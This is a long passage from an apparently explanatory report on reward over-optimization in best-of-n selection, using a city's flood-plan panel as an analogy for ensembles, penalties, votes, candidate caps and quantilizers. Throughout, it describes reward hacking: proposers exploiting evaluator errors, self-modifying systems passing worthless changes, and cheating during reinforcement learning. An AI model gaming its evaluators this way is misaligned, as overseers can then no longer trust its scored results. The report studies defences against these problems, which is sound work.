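The city might therefore do better to add a less accurate evaluator whose errors are independent of the first panel's. Suppose it can add either a second, equally accurate panel whose errors correlate at 0.8 with the first's, or an outside specialist whose errors have twice the variance but are independent. If the first panel's error variance is 1, averaging its scores with the second panel's gives an error variance of 0.9, while averaging them with the specialist's gives 0.75.

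### What a disagreement penalty can detect

To see what the penalty responds to, split each evaluator's score into three parts:

score = quality + shared error + own error

A plan's quality and the evaluators' shared error shift every score by the same amount, so they don't affect the variance between evaluators. If every evaluator overrates the barrier by 27 points, the penalty for disagreement is the same as if none of them did. Using the lowest score doesn't remove the shared error either, because that score also includes all 27 points.

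The penalty isn't guaranteed to help with evaluators' own errors either. If those errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same spread for every plan, the variance of the scores carries no information about whether their average is too high, so subtracting it only adds noise to the ranking. The lowest score is also noisier than the average. With five independent evaluators, choosing the plan with the highest minimum score gives a plan worth about 2.1, compared with 2.29 when choosing by the average.

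The cautious rules help when evaluators disagree more about overrated plans than about other plans, as they did about the barrier once the specialist joined. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

### Ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the three rules in a simulation like Gao and colleagues', where a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the truth. The proposer had 1.4 billion parameters and the main evaluators had 44 million. Five evaluators started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the last layer, which produces the score.

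The researchers selected from up to 12,500 answers per question. In half of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the training labels at random, because human labellers disagree roughly that often.

The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single evaluator's average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels. Quality never fell as the number of answers grew when the ensemble used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall with flipped labels when the ensemble used the average score. Many values of λ worked about equally well. Adding a fourth evaluator helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

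Ensembles still helped when the evaluators were larger or had more training data. Even when each evaluator had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the proposer, combining five of them with either cautious rule worked better than using one.

When the researchers trained the proposer instead of selecting among its answers, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty added. A single evaluator needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which lowered quality a lot. With noisy labels, the evaluators' disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the proposer was trained against their average, but only about 20% when a disagreement penalty was added. So the average did let the proposer drift towards answers that some of the evaluators overrated, and the penalty mostly prevented it.

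This set-up gave ensembles an advantage because the labels were flipped at random, so the errors didn't favour any particular sort of answer. A real panel might consistently favour handsome drawings, and all five evaluators would learn that preference from its choices.

### Ensembles that differ from pretraining onward

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people and varied how much the evaluators had in common. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, using a different random seed each time, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. One kind of ensemble combined five reward models with different pretraining, and the other combined five with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning.

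The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, chosen by best-of-64 using the average score. Each figure is how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original proposer.

| Size of each evaluator (parameters) | Single evaluator | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
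| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Five 770-million-parameter evaluators with different pretraining did about as well as one with 3 billion parameters. On conversations with an AI assistant, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller. With best-of-32 at the largest size, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the evaluators, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test at the largest size with a separate language model, PaLM 2, as judge. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single evaluators. Ensembles with different pretraining were clearly better than those with shared pretraining for summaries, but the difference on conversations could be due to chance.

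The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of evaluators. When the evaluators had different pretraining and 3 billion parameters each, choosing by the average score won 90.0% of the time, subtracting the standard deviation won 89.5%, and using the lowest score won 88.3%. The last two rules, which are more cautious, did slightly better than the average only for summaries with the smaller evaluators. These results are weaker evidence for penalizing disagreement than the simulation with flipped labels, but they come from best-of-64, which applies much less selection pressure than best-of-12,500.

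### Why different pretraining helped

On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate, but they often disagreed about which output was best. When two of the largest reward models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't.

The measured gain also depended on which evaluator did the scoring. With best-of-64, the chosen summary beat a random one by an average of 2.21 points when scored by the evaluator that chose it, 1.96 when scored by evaluators with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by evaluators with different pretraining. So evaluators with the same pretraining revealed only about half of the exaggeration that those with different pretraining did.

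Pretraining determines which features of a text a model represents, and fine-tuning on comparisons then assigns scores to those features. The comparisons constrain the scores only for texts like the ones people compared. For unusual texts, the score depends heavily on the features learned in pretraining, which five copies of one pretrained model share. In the city's case, this would be like appointing five panels that had all learned hydrology from the same textbook.

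### Errors that every evaluator shared

Different pretraining still left many errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues trained proposers against ensembles whose five members had different pretraining, and found several habits that the ensemble did nothing to stop:

- About half of the assistant's answers came to contain lists. In the human comparisons, about 8% did, and people hadn't preferred them.
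- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with no figures in it can't get a figure wrong.

Nearly all the members rewarded these habits when the researchers trained against each one separately, so there was little disagreement to penalize. The researchers explain this with an older finding that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. This is a problem for penalizing disagreement, because hard optimization leads to those unfamiliar cases. These examples come from training, which moved the proposers much further than best-of-64 would.

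Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for training with a KL penalty. Suppose developers draw k evaluators independently from some source, such as repeated training runs, and average their scores. As k grows, the quality of the trained model's outputs approaches what training with the source's average evaluator would achieve, and the remaining difference shrinks like 1/√k. If that average evaluator is unbiased, the ensemble approaches the performance of a perfect evaluator, but if it overrates lists, a larger ensemble only reproduces that bias more closely. The guarantee also weakens rapidly as the KL penalty gets smaller, so stronger optimization may need many more evaluators for the same protection.

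### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If evaluators agree about unfamiliar answers without good reason, a penalty could target unfamiliarity directly. Yu and colleagues, whose reward model lost accuracy on mathematics as the number of answers grew, tested such a penalty, which they call caution. It needs only one reward model.

The method uses the reward model's internal activity, the numbers it computes partway through reading an answer. The researchers trained a second, smaller network to predict those numbers, using ordinary answers that the proposer had written to practice questions. The predictions are accurate for answers like those and poor for unusual ones, so the size of the prediction error measures how unusual an answer is. Selection then uses

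score = reward model's score − λ × squared prediction error

Training the predictor requires questions but no human ratings or correct answers. The idea reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a system for visiting situations it predicts badly.

The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, but also tested it on harder problems. The table shows the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers.

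| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, and helped a little on MATH-500. In the laundry problem described earlier, the wrong answer that the reward model had ranked first out of 1,000 dropped to 996th.

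The last column shows that on the two harder tests, choosing the most ordinary-looking answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward model to the penalty raised final accuracy by less than a point. Part of the penalty's benefit came from formatting. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contained the right number, but some didn't present it in the required form. The penalty filtered those out, which a city could do for its plans with a checklist.

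Making the predictor more accurate didn't improve the penalty. Larger networks had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones, but selection with them was slightly less accurate, apparently because they also predicted the unusual answers well. The choice of what to predict mattered more. When the researchers trained the predictor on the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal activity, final accuracy on GSM8K never rose above 75%.

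Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. But the proof excludes the city's hardest problem by assuming that the reward model is exactly right about the features that ordinary answers have, and wrong only about other features, which have no bearing on quality. If most of the barrier plans contain the same mistake about silt, the penalty does not reduce their scores for it, because the mistake is familiar. And if nearly every draft raises the river wall, an excellent plan to restore the floodplain loses points for being unusual.

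The experiments used one small proposer and only questions with definite answers. The researchers compared the penalty with several other selection rules but not with an ensemble, so it isn't clear whether the penalty or an ensemble gives more protection with the same resources.

### Majority votes by AI judges

When evaluators give verdicts instead of scores, the natural way to combine them is a vote. A majority vote strengthens whatever most judges already believe about a plan, so it can raise the acceptance of bad plans as well as good ones. Iyengar derives exactly when it does more harm than good. With many candidates, a vote lowers the precision ceiling, the share of accepted plans that are good, if

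growth in acceptance of bad plans > growth in acceptance of good plans

Growth here is the share that a majority accepts divided by the share that a single judge accepts.

In one of his examples, recast as flood plans, 40% of the drafts are good. Every judge accepts the same nine-tenths of the good plans and rejects the rest, so adding judges doesn't change which good plans are accepted. Among the bad plans, 60% are persuasive and have a 75% chance of fooling any one judge, while the others have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of the bad plans, but a majority vote among very many judges accepts 60%, because it accepts all the persuasive ones. Precision, the share of accepted plans that are good, therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

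Precision can rise even when false acceptances increase. If judges instead accept each good plan 60% of the time, a vote among many judges accepts all the good plans. Precision then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the vote accepts as many bad plans as before.

Iyengar checked this on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using verdicts from eight AI judges. Each vote came from a judge picked at random, so when an answer got nine votes, some came from the same judge.

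| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in acceptance of wrong answers, nine votes against one | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Growth in acceptance of right answers | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling, one vote | 71.8% | 56.9% |
| Average precision ceiling, nine votes | 71.7% | 63.8% |
| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make, and nine votes lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges were more likely to disagree about wrong answers. Nine votes raised the ceiling on 86% of these questions, and the gain grew from 1.2 points with 4 candidates to 4.8 points with 64.

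Votes also use computing power that could generate more candidates. Iyengar counted each vote as using the same compute as one more answer, and compared strategies that used the same total compute. Always collecting nine votes scored 1.7 points below the best strategy on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using a single vote scored only 0.1 points below the best strategy on MATH-500, but 2.6 points below it on GPQA.

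Combining scores instead of votes gave the opposite pattern. The aggregated score described earlier beat the judges' verdicts on MATH-500 but did worse than a single verdict on GPQA. However, the methods also select answers differently, since the aggregated score takes the top-rated answer while the verdicts work as a filter. The poor result on GPQA may therefore come from the highest scores being unreliable rather than from combining evaluators.

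Iyengar recommends settling such choices with a small trial on questions with known answers. The trial has to record the judges' error rates on each question. When he used only their average error rates, he predicted that nine votes would add 10.0 points on GPQA with 64 candidates. When he used the rates for each question, he predicted 4.6, close to the 4.8 he measured.

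## Does limiting the number of candidates help?

Limiting the number of candidates protects the city against harmful plans that are rare but appeal to the panel. It does little if such plans are common, and it excludes good plans that a longer list would have included. To choose the best limit, the city would need to know how good many past plans were, which it doesn't know.

### What a cap guarantees

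The density ratio implies that best-of-n makes any kind of plan at most n times as likely as it is in a single draft, however badly the panel judges. If a share p of drafts are harmful, the worst panel picks a harmful plan whenever the list includes one.

| Share of drafts that are harmful | Worst case with 10 candidates | Worst case with 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
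| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | nearly 100% |

This guarantee holds for any panel, but the city has to know p. If engineers thoroughly check 100 random drafts and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3%. At 3%, best-of-10 could still pick a harmful plan 26% of the time. To bring that worst case down to 1%, they would have to check about 3,000 drafts without finding a harmful one.

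*Whether or Where?* gives a related guarantee for a panel whose judgement fails only at the top of its ranking. If quality runs from 0 to 100 and the fault affects only the top 0.1% of plans, it can lower the winner's expected quality by at most 1 point with 10 candidates, 9.5 points with 100 and 63 points with 1,000. The paper also proves that good results up to some list length never rule out a fall to the proposer's average on longer lists. A city that has tested its panel on lists of 50 therefore has no evidence about lists of 500.

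### How many turning points?

Hadi Khalaf and colleagues at Harvard studied how to choose n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their main theorem covers selection rules whose strength depends on one number, such as n in best-of-n, where a higher number always shifts the odds towards higher-scoring outputs. According to the theorem, average quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. That leaves four patterns:

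- Quality keeps rising.
- Quality rises and then falls (over-optimization).
- Quality falls and then rises, which they call "reward grokking".
- Quality falls from the start.

In their worked example, quality is highest for outputs that outscore about 92% of the others and drops to zero at the very top of the ranking. On a scale where the best output has a quality of 1, a random output averages 0.19. Best-of-n averages 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, 0.32 with 80 and 0.03 with 1,000.

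The theorem is too broad as stated, because quality can switch between rising and falling more than once as the panel's ratings increase. Suppose the half of the plans that the panel rates lowest have an average quality of 40, the next 40% average 80, the next 9.9% average only 20, and the top 0.1% average 90.

| Candidates | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54 |
| 3 | 59 |
| 10 | 42 |
| 40 | 24 |
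| 100 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 64 |

The proof relies on a result about how often a fixed function changes sign, but the function in the proof changes with n. *Whether or Where?* proves a more careful version, in which the best-of-n curve turns no more often than the curve of quality against approval rank. If quality rises with approval and then falls, the best-of-n curve can have only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues' four patterns are therefore a good guide in simple cases. But in this example, a city that stopped adding candidates when results first dipped would settle on three and miss the better results at 1,000.

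### Tuning the number of candidates

Khalaf and colleagues offer a method called HedgeTune for finding the best n. It needs a sample of outputs with both approval scores and quality scores. It converts the approval scores to percentiles, calculates how average quality would change if n rose slightly, and finds the n at which that change is zero. It reuses the same sample for every n, so it doesn't require a separate trial for each one.

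They also use HedgeTune to tune two variants of best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every candidate has an equal chance, and when λ is very large, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 0.1, the five flood plans from the start of the report, with marks of 91, 74, 71, 66 and 40, would give the overrated barrier a 71% chance of winning, the higher river wall 13%, the pumping stations 10% and the restored floodplain 6%. A lower λ reduces the influence of one very high mark without shortening the list.

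*Best-of-Poisson* takes the top-scoring candidate from a list whose length is one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. For any average approval score, an ideal reweighting of the proposer's outputs reaches that score with the least KL divergence, but sampling from it directly is impractical. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of that ideal. The cap's guarantee still holds, with the average list length in place of n. But best-of-Poisson doesn't correct the evaluator's mistakes, and in the experiments its quality also rose and then fell.

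In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as their true quality. They set each approval score equal to quality, except that they reversed the order among the top 5, 10, 15 or 20% of summaries, depending on the version. They measured how often the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 candidates.

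This fault is mild, because even with a very long list, best-of-n picks the worst summary in the top 5%, which is still better than 95% of all the summaries. The experiment shows that a small error at the top of the ranking measurably worsens the chosen summary, but it doesn't test a case like the river-trapping barrier, where the top-rated plan is a disaster.

Their other experiment used reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons as evaluators, and a larger reward model as the gold standard for quality. Each question had 12,600 answers. With some evaluators, quality rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. With others, quality fell as soon as there was more than one candidate, so the best cap was one. In the first case, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached about the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost level as candidates were added.

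A fairer test of a cap uses separate data to choose it. *Whether or Where?* did this for 65 combinations of reward model and task, setting a cap only where the top-scoring answers in one half of the data were worse than average. On the other half, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32. The gain was 9.2 points in the six combinations with the worst top-scoring answers. A soft selection rule did about equally well. So a cap can help a lot when an evaluator's highest scores are unreliable, but such evaluators were uncommon.

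Soft selection also gave modest gains in robotics. Khattar and colleagues, who ran the robot experiment mentioned earlier, tested it on 60 simulated tasks, with 75 candidate actions at each choice and an evaluator that predicted each action's result. Soft selection raised the share of attempts completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% when the evaluator underestimated how strongly the robot arm would respond, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it overestimated the response, and only from 44.5% to 45.8% when it wrongly predicted where objects would be. The best λ depended on the fault, and a very low λ lost most of the benefit of selection.

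### Calibration needs known quality

This tuning depends on information planners rarely have. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n is optimal by one standard, but only when n is well tuned. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs true quality scores, and suggest getting them from an AI judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use.

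For the flood plans, that would mean asking a more senior panel. If that panel shared the first panel's mistakes, the calibration would make the list too long.

The city would also need a lot of data, because best-of-100 depends mainly on the top 1% of the ranking. A set of 200 plans of known quality has only two plans in that range, and the city would need 1,000 plans to have ten. If it learned about quality only by building one plan every five years, collecting the data would take 5,000 years.

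Settings that work for one kind of task may also fail on another. The robotics researchers used three tasks to adjust the evaluator's weights for safety and progress, then tested the new weights on 57 other tasks. When the evaluator overestimated the arm's response, safe completions rose from 52.3% to 53.9%. When it underestimated the response, safe completions fell from 54.2% to 48.8%.

### Raising the bar as the list grows

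Instead of stopping at a fixed number, the city could demand more of each new plan as it tries more of them. Suppose it already has a plan, and switches only if a new one beats the old one's mark by some margin. A new plan that is no better can still win by luck. If errors follow a bell curve, the luckiest of N such plans gets an error of about the size calculated earlier for the highest of N draws. To keep such plans out, a bar of z standard errors has to satisfy roughly

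z²/2 ≥ log N, or z ≥ √(2 log N)

The table compares a fixed bar, which lets through one in twenty worthless plans, with a bar that rises with the number of candidates to keep the chance that any worthless plan passes at or just below 5%.

| Plans tried | Chance of a lucky pass with a fixed bar of 1.64 standard errors | Rising bar (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.58 |
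| 100 | 99.4% | 3.29 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.89 |

If the standard error is five marks, a new plan must win by about 8 marks when it is the only one tried, and by about 16 when it is one of a hundred. With the higher threshold, the city will usually reject a plan that is really better by 10 marks.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, proved that a bar of this kind can't rise much more slowly. They studied AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and test each change on the same set of tasks. For a broad class of tests, if z²/2 stays below log N by a fixed percentage, a worthless change is almost certain to pass eventually, provided the set of tasks is large enough.

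The bar has to rise even faster if the proposer learns from earlier decisions. In Sun and colleagues' proof, the proposer attaches an irrelevant feature to each real improvement, and each acceptance shows that the feature happens to score well on the test. The proposer then combines these features into one final change that passes but improves nothing. In the city's case, the proposer might learn from a series of approvals that the panel likes aerial photographs, historical maps and a foreword by the mayor, then submit the existing plan with all three added.

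They also tested acceptance rules on a program that predicts types of forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and each rule had 30 runs. The table gives results with 2,000 test cases. A false acceptance is an accepted change that didn't improve accuracy on separate data.

| Rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
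|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the largest gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Fixed bar, 5% error per test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Fixed bar, strict enough for 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Rising bar with pre-screening | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Accepting the largest gain each time ended up doing as well as the rising bar, because the false acceptances did little damage. The worst lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. The rising bar matters more when one bad choice can do serious harm.

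The most successful version's advantage over the strict fixed bar also owed a lot to pre-screening on separate data. In follow-up runs, the pre-screened version used the main test only about four times per run, while a version that used the main test every round accepted only one change per run. The pre-screened version therefore combined a rising bar with something close to a cap on the number of candidates tested.

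Raising the pass mark protects against plans that score well by luck, but not against a consistent bias in the panel's marks, and it can even make matters worse. In the earlier example of sound and flawed plans, almost every plan that cleared the highest pass mark was flawed. A city can raise the pass mark and keep looking if it trusts its panel's highest marks. Otherwise, it is safer with a short list.

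### How a cap can fail in practice

A cap on each list doesn't limit selection over a whole project. Sun and colleagues allowed only eight candidates per round, but that allowed up to 1,600 over 200 rounds. Selection accumulates over revisions, so the city would need to count every version the panel has compared, including those it rejected in earlier rounds.

Assembling a plan from separately chosen parts also gets around the cap. The robot in the earlier experiment chose a new action every five steps, up to 40 times per attempt. In one test, the researchers removed every action that the evaluator predicted would be unsafe. The robot still made 95 unsafe choices with five candidates and 161 with 75 candidates. A cap of five would have prevented some of these unsafe choices, but the robot would still have had up to 40 chances per attempt to make one.

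Language models can choose text in even smaller parts. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) examines a method that uses a reward model to guide the choice of each token. Strong guidance raised the average score, but GPT-4 judged the text as good as or better than the comparison text less than 40% of the time. Limiting the reward for each token prevented this, which suggests capping the influence of each choice as well as the number of candidates.

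A proposer can also search before it submits anything. Suppose it privately drafts 100 plans for each one it submits, choosing the one it expects the panel to like best. The city sees ten plans, but if the proposer predicts the panel's marks perfectly, the winner is the one the panel would mark highest out of 1,000. A harmful plan that appears once in 10,000 drafts, and that the panel likes best, would then win about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. The cap's guarantee still holds for the submitted plans, but harmful plans are no longer rare among them.

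Private search is less of a problem if it doesn't exploit the panel's mistakes. Under Sun and colleagues' rules, a proposer may compare many candidates on separate data and submit one, which counts as a single candidate. Similarly, a proposer could rank its drafts with a hydrological model whose errors are unrelated to the panel's. But if it ranks them by predicting what the panel will say, every private draft should count towards the cap.

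Training the proposer on approved plans has a similar effect, because it makes the panel's favourites more common in every later list. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a simple simulation of training with an imperfect evaluator. In one version, the share of answers that were correct rose briefly and then fell, while the share the evaluator accepted kept rising. In another version, the evaluator accepted the same share at the start but rejected different answers, and both shares kept rising.

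Checking the approved examples before training can help. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers removed examples of cheating from a language model's initial training data, and cheating stayed near zero during later reinforcement learning. The paper recommends this when someone can verify the examples. The city can remove plans with errors it has already found, but it would miss the overrated plans that still look good, which it most needs to remove.

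## Does choosing at random among the best-rated plans help?

If the proposer rarely writes harmful plans, choosing at random from the best-rated tenth keeps the chance of picking one low, however long the list is. In return, the city gives up some average quality.

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best-rated fraction q of the candidates instead of taking the top one. In the first example, with five plans and q at 40%, it would pick either the barrier or the higher river wall, with an equal chance of each. Their average quality is 67, compared with 64 for the barrier, which best-of-n would pick.

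Jessica Taylor proposed the rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. Taylor's 2016 paper, summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, was about AI systems whose stated goal leaves something out, such as a system told to make money on the stock market with no penalty for causing a crash. Taylor's system would start from actions people might plausibly take, rank them by expected benefit and pick at random from the top. For the flood plans, the proposer's drafts replace the human actions, and the panel's marks replace the expected benefit.

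### The guarantee

Suppose the city orders n drafts and picks at random from the best n × q of them. Each draft then has at most a 1/(n × q) chance of winning. If the proposer writes a certain plan with probability p, then

chance of picking that plan ≤ n × p × 1/(n × q) = p/q

The n cancels, so the length of the list doesn't matter. Multiplying both sides by the harm the plan would do, and adding up over all possible plans, gives Taylor's guarantee:

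expected harm after selection ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a random draft

If the city picks at random from the top-rated 10% of drafts, the expected harm is at most ten times that of a random draft. For the top 1%, it is at most a hundred times. This limit holds however badly the panel judges, and the city doesn't have to know which plans are harmful. But it assumes that harm is never negative, so a good plan can't cancel out a bad one.

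MIRI adds that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected scores. If a rule picked some plan with a probability above p/q, and all the harm lay in that plan, the rule would break the guarantee. A rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore give every plan a probability of p/q or less. Within that limit, it gets the highest expected score by giving the top-rated plans the full p/q until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

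### The price in average quality

The barrier that would trap river water behind the city appears on average once in 1,000 drafts and always gets the highest rating. Picking at random from the top-rated 10% selects it about 1% of the time, whether there are ten drafts or a million. Picking the highest-rated of 1,000 drafts selects it 63% of the time.

The table assumes a very long list and the fair panel from earlier, whose errors vary as much as quality does. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average draft, and the harmful barrier is ten standard deviations below that average.

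| Random choice from | Expected quality without the harmful barrier | Chance of picking the barrier | Expected quality with the barrier among the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.56 | 0.2% | 0.54 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1% | 1.13 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 10% | 0.72 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 100% | −10 |

If no draft were harmful, best-of-1,000 would give the city a plan worth 2.29, and choosing at random from the top 10% would give up nearly half of that. When the drafts include the harmful barrier, choosing at random from the top 10% gives a plan worth 1.13, while best-of-1,000 gives one worth −5.5.

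Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit on risk and needs only ten drafts. But when no draft is harmful, its winner is worth somewhat less, 1.09 compared with 1.24 for a random choice from the top 10% of a long list.

### Why best-of-n can lose quality

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how much an imperfect evaluator can reduce expected quality. They start from ε, the evaluator's typical error on ordinary drafts, measured as the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error).

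After selection, the average error is the average over drafts of density ratio × error. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits this to the root mean square of the density ratio times ε. Under best-of-n the density ratio averages 1 and never exceeds n, so its square averages at most n. The winner's score can therefore exceed its quality by at most

ε × √n

on average. Suppose the panel marks every plan perfectly except one that it overrates by 100 points, and that this plan turns up once in 1,000 drafts. The typical error is then only 3.2 points, which looks harmless. But the limit is 32 points with 100 candidates and 100 points with 1,000. If the overrated plan always comes top, the actual exaggeration averages 9.5 and 63 points.

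More candidates also help, because good plans may be rare. Suppose the city wants to do as well as some better planner. Let C be the average density ratio of that planner's work, so a planner who wrote only plans from the proposer's best 1% would have a C of 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the better planner by at most about

(range of quality × C)/n + ε × √n

As the list grows, the first part shrinks and the second part rises. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like the second part, so the decline isn't just a weakness of the proof. Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only like ε^(2/3), so making the evaluator eight times as accurate would improve the guarantee only fourfold.

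Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves a guarantee that improves eightfold. It sets each plan's density ratio to

(score − cutoff)/β, or zero if the score is below the cutoff

The rule picks the cutoff that makes the ratios average 1. With the five flood plans and β at 8.4, the cutoff is 65. The barrier, with a mark of 91, then has a 62% chance of winning, the higher wall 21%, the pumping stations 14% and the floodplain 2%. A larger β lowers the cutoff and spreads the chances more evenly. Once the list is long enough, the guaranteed shortfall is about

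√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β

This no longer contains n. The best β is ε/√C, but the city knows neither number.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and chemistry questions, with the small model Phi-3-Mini as proposer and 8,192 answers per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the new rule raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the new rule or slightly better on those questions. The new rule did better in eight of the 12 combinations of reward model and test, often by less than the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the new rule, because the researchers used the best β in each case but kept n at 8,192.

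### Judging by comparisons

Adam Block, who worked on that paper, reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n a year later with Ved Sriraman. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, they judge a selection rule by its *win rate*, the chance that the chosen plan is really better than a random draft, counting a tie as half a win. They consider this measure more natural for evaluators trained on comparisons, since comparisons record which output people preferred but not by how much.

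The evaluator's error, ε, is now the share of random pairs of drafts that it ranks wrongly. Without constants and logarithms, the shortfall in win rate against a better planner is at most about

n × ε + the share of the better planner's work that is out of reach

The first term comes from the density ratio. Best-of-n selection makes any given plan at most n times as likely as it was before selection. When the chosen plan is paired with a random draft, any misranked pair is therefore also at most n times as likely. So if the panel misranks a share ε of ordinary pairs, it misranks at most n × ε of the pairs that include its own choice.

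The second term covers good plans that the proposer rarely writes. If a rule makes each plan at most 40 times as likely as the proposer does, it can choose from the best 1% of plans at most 40% of the time. It therefore can't match the other 60% of choices made by the planner who writes only plans from that group. With a limit of 100, it could match all of them.

Sriraman and Block prove that no rule using only drafts and scores can guarantee a much smaller shortfall. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore close to optimal by this measure. However, n can still be too large, because the first term grows without limit as n increases.

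To stop that growth, they look for the rule with the highest average score after a penalty on any density ratio above some number M. The solution is to choose at random from the top 1/M of plans, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Its shortfall is at most about

M × ε + the share out of reach at M + 1/n

Only the last term depends on the list's length, and it shrinks as the list grows. The city can order as many drafts as it can afford and use M to control the risk.

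Their proof also gives a guaranteed win rate. By the panel's own marks, a random choice from the top q of a long list beats a random draft with probability 1 − q/2, or 95% when q is 10%. Subtracting the largest possible effect of misranking leaves

real win rate ≥ 1 − q/2 − ε/q

If the panel misranks 1% of pairs, choosing at random from the top 10% wins at least 85% of the time. The guarantee is highest, at 86%, when q is √(2ε), here 14%. But if the panel misranks more than 12.5% of pairs, no q guarantees a win rate above the 50% of a random pick. The AI judges of research ideas described earlier matched researchers' choices at most 73% of the time, so there would be no useful guarantee for them, though they might still do much better than the worst case.

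Sriraman and Block write that the new rule's performance "provably does not decay with N". Their guarantee doesn't weaken as the list grows, but the results can still get worse. If the city chooses from the top 0.1%, its chance of picking the river-trapping barrier rises from 63% with 1,000 drafts towards 100% with a much longer list. The guarantee doesn't weaken in this case because it was already worthless at that setting. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual method where results don't need to hold steady on longer lists.

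### Win rate hardly registers a rare disaster

Each comparison a plan loses counts as one loss, whether the plan is slightly worse than the alternative or would flood the city. The next table uses the same fair panel and harmful barrier as before.

| Rule | Win rate | Expected quality if the barrier is 10 standard deviations below average | Expected quality if it is 100 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 79% | 0.98 | 0.08 |
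| Best of 100 | 83% | 0.65 | −7.9 |
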